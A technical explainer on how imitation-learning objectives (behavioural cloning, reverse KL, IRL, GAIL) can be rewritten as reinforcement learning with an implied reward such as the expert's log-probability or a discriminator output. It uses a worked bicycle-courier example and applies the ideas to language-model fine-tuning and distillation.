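# Imitation learning as reinforcement learning with an implied reward: expert log-probability and discriminator rewards

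## Background: demonstrations, policies and rewards

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. In reinforcement learning, a system instead learns to maximise its total reward, where the reward is a number that scores each step of its behaviour. The two overlap mathematically, because some algebra turns several objectives for copying an expert into reinforcement learning objectives with a particular reward. In one case, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert would choose it. In another, the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert rather than the learner. These rewards follow from the decision to copy the expert, and no designer chose them to represent what the expert wants.

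The "expert" in this literature is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, skilled or not, and the "learner" is the system in training.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a bicycle courier is carrying a parcel and reaches a junction. The bridge and the hill both lead straight to the customer's door, but the bridge has a toll and the hill is exhausting. The river path is free and flat but takes two stages, first to the riverbank and then to the door.

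The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, defined here as in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). A state s is a situation that calls for a choice (here the junction, the riverbank or the door), and an action a is one of the available choices. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In the courier's case every transition is certain. The reward r(s,a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the return is the sum of the discounted rewards along a route.

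Let a delivery be worth 5 and the toll cost 1, and let the effort of the hill cost 4.

| Route from the junction | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| River path | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Bridge | 4 | none | 4 |
| Hill | 1 | none | 1 |

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected return from a state under a policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

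Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

For the river path this is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The last column of the table therefore lists the three action values at the junction.

A courier who cares only about return should take the river path every time. The value of any policy at the junction is the average of the three action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Any probability on the bridge or the hill therefore lowers the value, unless that route ties with the river path, and even then some deterministic policy does as well as any mixture. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to another difficulty, which is that the best action does not vary smoothly with the reward. If the toll falls from 1 to 0.6, the courier's best route stays the same, but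 if it falls to 0.4, every trip moves to the bridge.

### Entropy and the soft-optimal policy

Recorded behaviour is rarely so uniform. Researchers often model an expert who varies by adding a payment for randomness, which they measure with entropy:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions a.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains entropy as average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely (about 1.10 for three actions, with natural logarithms). The entropy-regularised objective is the expected value of

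Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], summed over the time steps t,

where the entropy weight λ sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The policy that maximises it, the soft-optimal policy, has a closed form:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Q and V now include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. The exponential comes from maximising Σ π(a)Q(a) + λH(π) over the action probabilities in one state. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the objective, so Q(a) − λ log π(a) must be the same for every action. This gives π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy is never deterministic because −λ log π(a) grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so giving a small probability to an action that had none always increases the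 objective, however poor the action.

For the courier, the entropy weight changes the mix of routes like this:

| λ | River path | Bridge | Hill | V at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.50 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 37.1% | 1.8% | 4.99 |
| 10 | 37.7% | 35.8% | 26.5% | 14.27 |

At λ = 1, the courier's expected return is 4.25 and its entropy bonus is 0.74, for a total of 4.99. Always taking the river path would give a return of 4.5 and no entropy bonus. As λ shrinks to zero, the optimal policy converges to the ordinary one, which maximizes expected return alone.

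A soft-optimal expert reveals more about its action values than an ordinary expert does. If a courier always takes the river path, an observer can infer only that the path's action value is at least as high as the others. If the courier is soft-optimal with λ = 1, the observer can also calculate the gap from the choice probabilities, since log(61.1/37.1) is 0.5, the difference between 4.5 and 4. But action values combine the immediate reward with everything expected later, and Cao and colleagues consider separating the two the basic difficulty of inferring rewards.

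### Two directions of KL divergence

Copying needs a measure of how far the learner is from the expert, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the log-ratio of two probabilities, and the result depends on whose behaviour supplies the average. Write π_E for the expert's policy and π for the learner's. In a single state, with both sums running over the actions:

- forward KL: KL(π_E‖π) = Σ π_E(a) log(π_E(a)/π(a))
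- reverse KL: KL(π‖π_E) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_E(a))

Both are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. For example, suppose the expert is the courier at λ = 1, whose route probabilities are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02 after rounding, and there are two imperfect learners. One almost always takes the river path (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The other picks the three routes with equal probability.

| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
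|---|---|---|
| Nearly always river path | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Even split | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The two learners rank in opposite order under forward and reverse KL. Forward KL penalizes the first learner heavily because it hardly ever takes the bridge, which the expert takes on 37% of trips. Reverse KL penalizes the second heavily because it rides over the hill on a third of trips, which the expert almost never does. Forward KL is infinite if the learner rules out something the expert does, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner does something the expert never would. A learner too simple to match the expert exactly will therefore spread its probability over all the expert's usual choices if it minimizes forward KL, and tend to concentrate on some of them if it minimizes reverse KL.

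### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning, the most direct way to copy an expert, treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem. The states are inputs, the expert's actions are labels, and the learner maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. With enough data, this amounts to minimising forward KL in the states the expert visited, because forward KL is the expected value of −log π(a|s) minus the expert's entropy, which does not depend on π.

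Cloning is weak because it trains the learner to match the expert only in the states the expert visited. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 8* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, roughly estimates the effect. If a learner errs with probability ε at each of T steps and the errors are independent, it makes about εT errors. If instead one error takes it into unfamiliar states where it keeps erring, the total can grow with εT². Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is one in the first case and roughly fifty in the second. How much this matters in practice is less settled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which cloning does not deteriorate over long tasks if training minimises the loss exactly, but adds that exact minimisation cannot be guaranteed for models such as neural networks.

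A full comparison of expert and learner has to include where each of them ends up as well as what each does there. The occupancy measure does this. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over the time steps t,

the discounted number of times a policy visits a state and takes an action there. For the courier at λ = 1 it is 0.61 for the river path, 0.37 for the bridge, 0.02 for the hill, and 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55 for riding on from the riverbank. Multiply each entry by its reward, add up, and the result is the expected return of 4.25. Ho and Ermon use a known result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the expert's occupancy measure and matching the expert's policy are the same goal.

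Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so, in the given environment. This reward may still be useful when a change of circumstances makes the old policy useless. For example, if a courier's usual river path floods, knowing what the courier values helps more in working out a new route than a record of past trips does.

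Cao and colleagues trace the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function could be recovered from optimal control behaviour, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover utilities from choices. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal and called degeneracy the "key issue", because a great many rewards meet that condition. (Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 paper with noticing this; Arora and Doshi credit the later one.) For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards, preferring those that separate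 the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also called the recovery of exact rewards "ill-posed", and introduced randomness to deal with the problem. They wanted to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. In their model for deterministic environments, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A soft-optimal policy with λ = 1 and no discounting has the same property, because multiplying its action probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves the exponential of the total reward divided by a constant.

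Ho and Ermon work with a later form of the method, maximum causal entropy IRL. Written in terms of rewards, it chooses r to maximise

E_πE[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π)),

where E[r] is the expected return and H(π) the discounted entropy along the way. The first term is the expert's score, and the second is the best score that any policy could reach once entropy counts too. The all-zero reward now does badly as an explanation of the courier, because a soft-optimal courier with nothing to gain would split trips evenly between the three routes. Plenty of other rewards still fit.

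### Language models as decision processes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) treats this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same construction without discounting. In that paper, the process ends at an end-of-sequence token and gives a single reward for the finished response at that point, with zero reward for every earlier token.

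This process differs from the courier's city in two ways. First, its transitions are deterministic. Second, each state contains the whole text, so two different beginnings can never lead to the same state, and the possible texts form a tree. The courier, by contrast, can reach one door by three routes.

For language models, behavioural cloning is ordinary training by next-token prediction. Pre-training on large collections of text and supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses both work this way, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats both as imitation. The expert may be the people who wrote the text, whose probabilities nobody can observe, or another language model. Anyone who can run that model can obtain the probability it gives to every token, so the log-probability reward is easy to compute.

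Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that supervised fine-tuning already learns an implicit reward for each token, one that "explains the expert demonstrations". Whether fitting the demonstrations is enough depends on what the reward is for. Suppose a second courier does not mind tolls, so the bridge is worth 5. This courier also likes the river view enough to add 1 to the first stage of the river path, and finds the hill a little easier, so it is worth 2. All three action values are 1 higher than the first courier's, and with λ = 1 both couriers divide their trips in identical proportions. If the city then abolishes the toll, the first courier switches to taking the bridge on 62% of trips, while the second carries on as before. Cao and colleagues make the general point that predicting behaviour in a changed environment can require the specific reward an agent faces,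 and a reward that merely reproduces the old behaviour may not be enough. If copying can always be written as reward maximisation, it is unclear what the reward reveals about the expert.

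## Derivation: the expert's log-probability as reward

The reward log π_E(a|s) comes from minimising the reverse KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, leaving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem.

### Cancelling the dynamics

A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) has this probability when the learner is acting:

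p_π(τ) = P(s₀) Π π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), multiplied over the time steps t.

The expert's version, p_E(τ), has π_E in place of π and is otherwise the same, since both act in one environment. The reverse KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the learner's trajectories:

KL(p_π‖p_E) = E_π[ log p_π(τ) − log p_E(τ) ].

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The terms log P(s₀) and log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) then appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

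KL(p_π‖p_E) = E_π Σ [ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's own choices is its entropy. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

E_π Σ [ log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

which is the entropy-regularised objective with r = log π_E, λ = 1 and no discounting. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, prove the identity for episodes of fixed length. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) reaches the same cancellation from an expert whose trajectories have probabilities proportional to exponentiated reward. Discounting fits in as well: Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats it as a probability of 1 − γ that any action ends the episode.

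We can check this with the courier example. For the expert with λ = 1, the log-probabilities of the river path, the bridge and the hill are −0.49, −0.99 and −3.99. A learner that takes these routes with probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 earns an average reward of −0.573 and has an entropy of 0.196. These add up to −0.377, which is, up to rounding, the negative of the reverse KL of 0.38 found earlier for this learner.

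### Why the entropy weight has to be 1

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best learner reproduces the expert's trajectories exactly. Working backwards from the end of an episode shows what the entropy weight contributes. At the last step there is no future to consider, and the soft-optimal value is

V(s) = log Σ exp(log π_E(a|s)) = log Σ π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0.

One step earlier, Q(s,a) is log π_E(a|s) plus a future value of zero, so V is zero again. The same holds at every earlier step, so the soft-optimal policy exp(Q − V) is π_E.

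With an entropy weight of 1, every state has the same value. Where the expert is unpredictable, its actions have low log-probabilities, but the learner's entropy bonus exactly offsets them. This result does not depend on the transition function, so π_E is soft-optimal for this reward in any environment with the same states and actions.

Changing the entropy weight changes the balance between the entropy term and the log-probability reward. Levine points out that this is equivalent to rescaling the reward, so halving the weight has the same effect as doubling every log-probability.

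### A learner that seeks out predictable states

Suppose an expert chooses L or R with probability 1/2 each. L leads to a state with one action. R leads to a state with four actions, which the expert takes equally often. The episode then ends.

The reward for the first choice is log 1/2 = −0.69 for both L and R. After L, the reward for the single action is log 1 = 0. After R, the reward for each of the four actions is log 1/4 = −1.39, and a learner that chooses among them with equal probability also gets an entropy bonus of 1.39λ. The state after R is therefore worth 1.39(λ − 1), and the odds of choosing L over R are 4 to the power (1 − λ)/λ.

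| Entropy weight λ | Value after L | Value after R | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.39 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.69 | 80% |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1.04 | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 100% |

The learner reproduces the expert's even split between L and R only when the weight is 1. As the weight falls, the learner increasingly goes where the expert's next action is easy to predict.

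When transitions are deterministic, the soft-optimal learner raises the expert's probability for each complete path to the power 1/λ and rescales. The path through L has probability 1/2, and each of the four paths through R has probability 1/8. At λ = 1/2, these become 1/4 and 1/64 before rescaling, so the learner is four times as likely to go through L as through R. At λ = 0, it takes only the most probable path.

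The tilt depends on the learner taking later rewards into account. If it sharpened the expert's probabilities in each state separately, L and R would stay tied at the first choice. Some algorithms used in practice also ignore later rewards. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a student language model writes text and a teacher model scores each token. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability, and the update weights the token by that reward minus the student's own log-probability, without counting the scores of later tokens. Predictability can still cause trouble in real training. In one of the paper's runs, the student drifted into long, repetitive text that the teacher itself rarely writes.

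This reward can also make episodes too short. Probabilities never exceed 1, so log π_E is never positive, and every step has a negative reward unless the expert is certain to take the chosen action. Suppose the expert stops with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise continues in the only way available. Its episodes last 10 steps on average. Stopping gives a reward of −2.30, and each step of delay adds −0.105, so a learner with no entropy bonus and no discounting always stops immediately. With an entropy bonus of weight λ = 1/2, the learner stops with probability 0.19 per step, and its episodes last 5.3 steps on average.

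Discounting can reverse this. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever gives a total discounted reward of −1.05, which is higher than the reward for stopping. Continuous actions are another exception, because probability densities can exceed 1, which makes their logarithms positive.

### Behavioural cloning as a policy gradient

Behavioural cloning, as explained earlier, minimises forward KL in the states the expert visited. The same objective comes from comparing whole trajectories, since the dynamics cancel here too and the average is over the expert's behaviour:

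KL(p_E‖p_π) = E_E Σ [ log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) makes the same identification for language models. Sun also shows that a forward KL between occupancy measures gives a slightly different loss, one that gives early tokens more weight because they belong to every longer prefix.

Reinforcement learning averages a reward over the learner's behaviour, so the cloning objective does not have the right form. Its gradient does, after one step of algebra. In a given state, multiply and divide by π(a|s):

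Σ π_E(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) · [π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)] · ∇log π(a|s).

The right-hand side is a policy gradient, the standard update that samples actions from the learner and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Here the reward is π_E(a|s)/π(a|s), and the states still come from the expert's demonstrations. The formula holds only if the learner gives nonzero probability to every action the expert takes.

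If the learner splits its trips evenly, the rewards for the courier's three routes are 1.83, 1.11 and 0.06. Training makes the learner more likely to take the river path, which lowers that path's reward. Once the learner matches the expert, every route has a reward of 1 and the average update is zero.

The ratio has to stay fixed while the gradient is taken. Its expected value is Σ π(a|s) · π_E(a|s)/π(a|s) = 1 for any such learner, so maximising it as an ordinary objective would not change the policy. Each update has the policy-gradient form, but the reward changes after every update.

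In most datasets there is a single recorded response y* to each prompt x, and nobody knows what else the expert might have written. The expert's probability then becomes an indicator, and the reward for a sampled response y is

1[y = y*] / π(y|x).

The reward is 1/π if a response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this reward for supervised fine-tuning in *On the Generalization of SFT*, as do Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *GFT*. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) instead use a reward of 1 for a match and show that cloning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound loosens as the learner moves away from the distribution that supplied the data.

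Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/π for unstable training and poor generalisation, since a demonstration that the model finds unlikely gets a very large reward. Gan and colleagues call the result "gradient explosion". The algebra alone doesn't support that conclusion. A response with probability one in a million would earn a reward of a million, but the learner would produce it only about once in a million samples. Supervised training uses the recorded response directly, so it doesn't need to sample it. With the usual softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, the slope of log π for a token with respect to any one score is never larger than 1 in magnitude.

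The remedy Wu and colleagues propose still had large effects. They multiply the loss on each token by the model's current probability for it, which cancels 1/π and leaves a constant reward for matching. On five mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% with the new weighting. In medicine, Zhu and colleagues found that the new weighting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Their model averaged 31.4% before training; after training on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% with the new weighting. They attribute the drop to drift away from the original model, and adding a penalty for drift raised the average to 42.0%.

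### What each objective leaves out

Forward and reverse KL have the same solution when the learner can match the expert exactly. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) begin by asking why cloning and competing methods perform so differently if they have the same optimum. Part of the reason is that they average over different states and actions.

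| Objective | States come from | Actions come from | What the expert must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Expert | Expert | Recorded actions |
| DAgger | Learner and expert | Expert | Actions for states the learner reaches |
| Reverse KL | Learner | Learner | Probabilities for the learner's actions |

DAgger is an algorithm that lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it should have done.

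Cloning ignores states that the expert never visits. Reverse KL takes such a state into account as soon as the learner starts reaching it, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer reverse KL.

A loss averaged over the learner's own states can still miss a serious mistake. Ke and colleagues describe a racing car that leaves the track at once and then does exactly what the expert would do on the grass. DAgger's average loss is small because the car agrees with the expert in nearly every state it visits. Reverse KL penalizes the first wrong turn heavily because the expert would almost never make it.

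Reverse KL has a weakness too, because the learner gets no feedback on actions it never tries. Suppose the learner in the earlier example chooses L almost every time. Its exact divergence from the expert is then about 0.69, so the objective does penalize the mismatch. But the learner estimates its gradient from samples, which almost never include R. Cui and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Their successful students became much more reliable at mathematics, but extra sampling and manual checks showed that the untrained student could also solve every problem they solved.

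The difference is clearest when the learner is limited to a few policies. Ke and colleagues consider an expert that picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner must choose from three fixed policies: always a, always b, or a mixture M of all three actions. For example, M might pick a and b 10% of the time each and c the other 80%.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
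|---|---|---|
| Always a (or always b) | infinite | 0.69 |
| Mixture M | 1.61 | infinite |

Forward KL selects M, which on four tries out of five does something the expert never does. Reverse KL keeps only one of the expert's two habits. Ke and colleagues compare this to steering around a tree. Experts pass on the left or the right, and a cloned driver that can only represent one average direction hits the trunk. Losing a habit is the safer mistake there, but it would be a worse one if the aim were to learn how a population of drivers behaves.

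Reverse KL also needs log π_E for the actions the learner chose in the states it reached. A teacher model can supply this value, but Sun notes that with recorded demonstrations it is unknown and has to come from a trained classifier.

### Reward plus a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with a reward r(x) for a response x and a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The objective is

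E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that its solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* back in turns the objective into −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. Training therefore minimises a reverse KL, with π* in the place of the expert. By the identity above, the learner is also maximising log π*(x) plus entropy with a weight of 1.

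In the Bayesian reading, π₀ is a prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. If the original model gives two replies probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1, the second reply's probability rises to 23% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

Korbak and colleagues think this explains the penalty better than reinforcement learning does. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the response with the highest reward, and experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue have shown a corresponding loss of fluency and variety. Methods that minimise a forward KL to a target distribution work well, even though they have no equivalent reinforcement learning objective. They therefore argue that penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a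 redescription". Their view also separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. For instance, discarding bad outputs and sampling again can approximate a target without further training.

The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, but which one to prefer is open to dispute. Evidence ordinarily means something observed, whereas here it is a function that the developer chose, and the developer sets its strength through β. Levine's general version introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a step is "optimal", with probability exp(r), and then conditions on the answer being yes, although nobody observes that variable.

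People also disagree about whether variety is worth preserving. Someone who wants a correct proof or the best next move has little need for varied answers, and someone who does want variety could put it into the reward. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that one might care only about the single best output in translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution lets a model express uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. A more practical defence of the penalty, which doesn't depend on the Bayesian reading, is that reward models contain errors and a model that stays near π₀ has fewer opportunities to exploit them.

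Levine shows that when actions have uncertain outcomes, simply conditioning on success makes an agent too optimistic, as if it could influence its own luck. Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10 with equal probability. Its expected value is −5, but conditioning on success gives it a value of log(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰) = −0.69, so the agent would take it over a certain −2. Levine's correction holds the dynamics fixed and allows only the policy to change, which returns the gamble's value to −5. The imitation identity already holds the dynamics fixed, because expert and learner share one environment. Text generation avoids the problem because appending a token has a deterministic result, but results may be uncertain when a model queries a search engine or talks with a person.

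*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, and proposes a modified inference framework that accounts for another kind of uncertainty, what the agent has yet to learn. Korbak and colleagues also list gaps in their own account, including that it does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from π₀ during training.

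### From an implied reward to a goal

Every policy is soft-optimal for its own log-probability, including one that picks uniformly at random among four buttons and gets a reward of −1.39 whichever it presses. Because the identity holds for every policy, it can't be used to distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that don't, and it doesn't show that a system trained by imitation wants to produce whatever the expert would find probable.

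A lookup table that stores the expert's action probabilities for every state and samples actions from them is exactly optimal for the reward log π_E with an entropy weight of 1. It selects these actions without calculating a reward or predicting their consequences. The identity determines only which behaviour scores best, and many different mechanisms can produce that behaviour.

The reward log π_E also does not recover the expert's original rewards. Suppose the courier's river path floods, so that a trip to the riverbank now ends there with no delivery. A courier with the original rewards and λ = 1 would take the bridge on 94% of trips. A planner with the reward log π_E would still take the river path on 61% of trips, because that reward makes the old policy optimal under any transition function.

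The training method matters for the inference but doesn't settle it. Ordinary cloning computes no reward, and Wu and colleagues say that their reinforcement learning description of fine-tuning "serves solely as a theoretical lens". On-policy distillation is a harder case, because the training program does score the student's tokens by the teacher's log-probabilities and adjusts the student's weights accordingly. However, the student receives only the weight changes, not the scores.

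Cui and colleagues measured how closely those changes followed the teacher's scores. From a fixed set of the untrained student's responses, they compared the tenth that the teacher scored highest with the tenth it scored lowest. In the run that collapsed into repetition, the change in the student's log-probabilities over training was about 26 higher for the high-scoring group than for the low-scoring group. In a successful run the difference was 0.07. This is good evidence that training selected for the teacher's score, even when the text got worse. It is weaker evidence about the student's own goal, because a student that had only learned to repeat itself could show the same shift.

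A better test would use situations that were absent from training. A student that maximizes the teacher's log-probability should accept some less probable tokens now to reach text to which the teacher assigns high probability, and it should choose differently when the high-probability text changes. A student that had only learned a fixed habit would keep making the same choices despite that change.

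## Derivation: the discriminator's output as reward

When only recorded demonstrations are available, log π_E is unknown. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed, instead trains a discriminator and rewards the learner for state-action pairs that resemble the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second learns to distinguish them from real examples.

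Here D(s,a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon's paper uses the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that the pair came from the learner. The learner minimises log D as a cost, which becomes a reward of −log(1−D) in the notation used here. *RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions, first describing GAIL with a reward of −log D and then training its own discriminator to output the probability of the expert. The two are easy to mix up, and combining the formula from one with the classifier from the other rewards the learner for being easy to detect.

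### What the best discriminator computes

Rescale the occupancy measure so that it sums to 1. Then ρ(s,a) is the share of a policy's discounted visits that go to one state-action pair. If half the training examples come from the expert and half from the learner, the discriminator's expected log-likelihood for that pair is proportional to

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1−D).

The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1−D), and setting it to zero gives

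D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π).

If 30% of the expert's visits and 10% of the learner's go to a certain pair, three out of four examples of that pair came from the expert, so the best D is 0.75. The odds D/(1−D) are 3, which is the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. A classifier trained only on samples therefore estimates how much more often the expert visits a pair than the learner does. Arenz and Neumann point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) that this is easier than estimating the two distributions separately. It is still hard in large environments, especially for behaviour that neither the expert nor the learner has produced.

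### How GAIL works, and how it follows from IRL

GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy with a small step of reinforcement learning, using −log(1−D) as the reward.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

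They derived the method from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose we want the policy with the most entropy among those that match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The standard way to handle such constraints is to attach a price r(s,a), called a Lagrange multiplier, to each one:

H(π) + Σ r(s,a) [ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)], summed over all pairs.

For a fixed r, maximising this over policies is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with r as the reward. Choosing r to minimise this maximum is maximum causal entropy IRL, in the form given earlier. IRL is the dual of occupancy matching, and the reward it finds is a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair. If the learner visits a pair too rarely, the reward for that pair goes up. Older IRL methods were slow because they solved a complete reinforcement learning problem after each change to the reward.

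The expert's log-probability is one valid implied reward, but so is any other reward for which the expert's policy is soft-optimal.

Exact matching is impractical with limited data because most state-action pairs never appear in a small set of demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Earlier methods restricted rewards to weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, but they could imitate the expert closely only if those features could explain its behaviour. Ho and Ermon allow any positive reward r and subtract a penalty of r − log(1 − e^(−r)), averaged over the expert's pairs. The penalty is smallest at r = 0.69 and grows without limit as r approaches zero, so it discourages reward functions that give the expert's pairs almost no reward.

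With the learner held fixed, IRL now chooses r to maximise

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − E_E[r − log(1 − e^(−r))] = E_E[log(1 − e^(−r))] − E_π[r].

Substituting r = −log(1−D) turns 1 − e^(−r) into D, and the objective becomes

E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1−D)].

This is the discriminator's log-likelihood. Training the classifier and fitting the penalised reward are the same calculation.

Inserting the best D shows what the learner is minimising. Write m for the even mixture (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2. The discriminator's best score is then

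KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m) − 2 log 2.

The two KL terms sum to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (some authors define it as half this sum). It is zero when expert and learner behave identically, and the score is then −1.39, the score a classifier gets by always answering 50%. GAIL's full objective is to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus λH(π). *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, still presents GAIL both as IRL followed by reinforcement learning and as occupancy matching.

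GAIL needs an entropy weight of 0 to copy the expert exactly, whereas the log-probability reward needed a weight of 1. GAIL's divergence is already lowest when the learner matches the expert, so a positive weight pushes the learner to be more random than the expert. Ho and Ermon used a weight of 0 in eight of their nine tasks and 0.001 in the other.

### Several rewards from one discriminator

There are several ways to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, explain that −log(1−D) is not always practical because it gives little guidance when the learner is easy to detect. If one action raises D from 0.001 to 0.01, −log(1−D) rises by only 0.009, while log D rises by 2.3. Finn and colleagues add the two rewards to get log D − log(1−D).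 We can call this the log-ratio reward, because it equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π) for the best discriminator.

The reward that reduces a divergence is minus the divergence's derivative with respect to ρ_π(s,a). This derivative is the rate at which the mismatch grows as the policy visits the pair more often. For reverse KL, Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/ρ_E), the derivative is log(ρ_π/ρ_E) + 1. The 1 makes no difference because the visit shares always sum to 1, so the reward is the log-ratio log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

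| Reward | ρ_E = 0.3, ρ_π = 0.1 | ρ_E = 0.1, ρ_π = 0.3 | Learner matches expert | Divergence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.69 | KL(m‖ρ_E), from the mixture to the expert |
| −log(1−D) | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 | Reverse KL |
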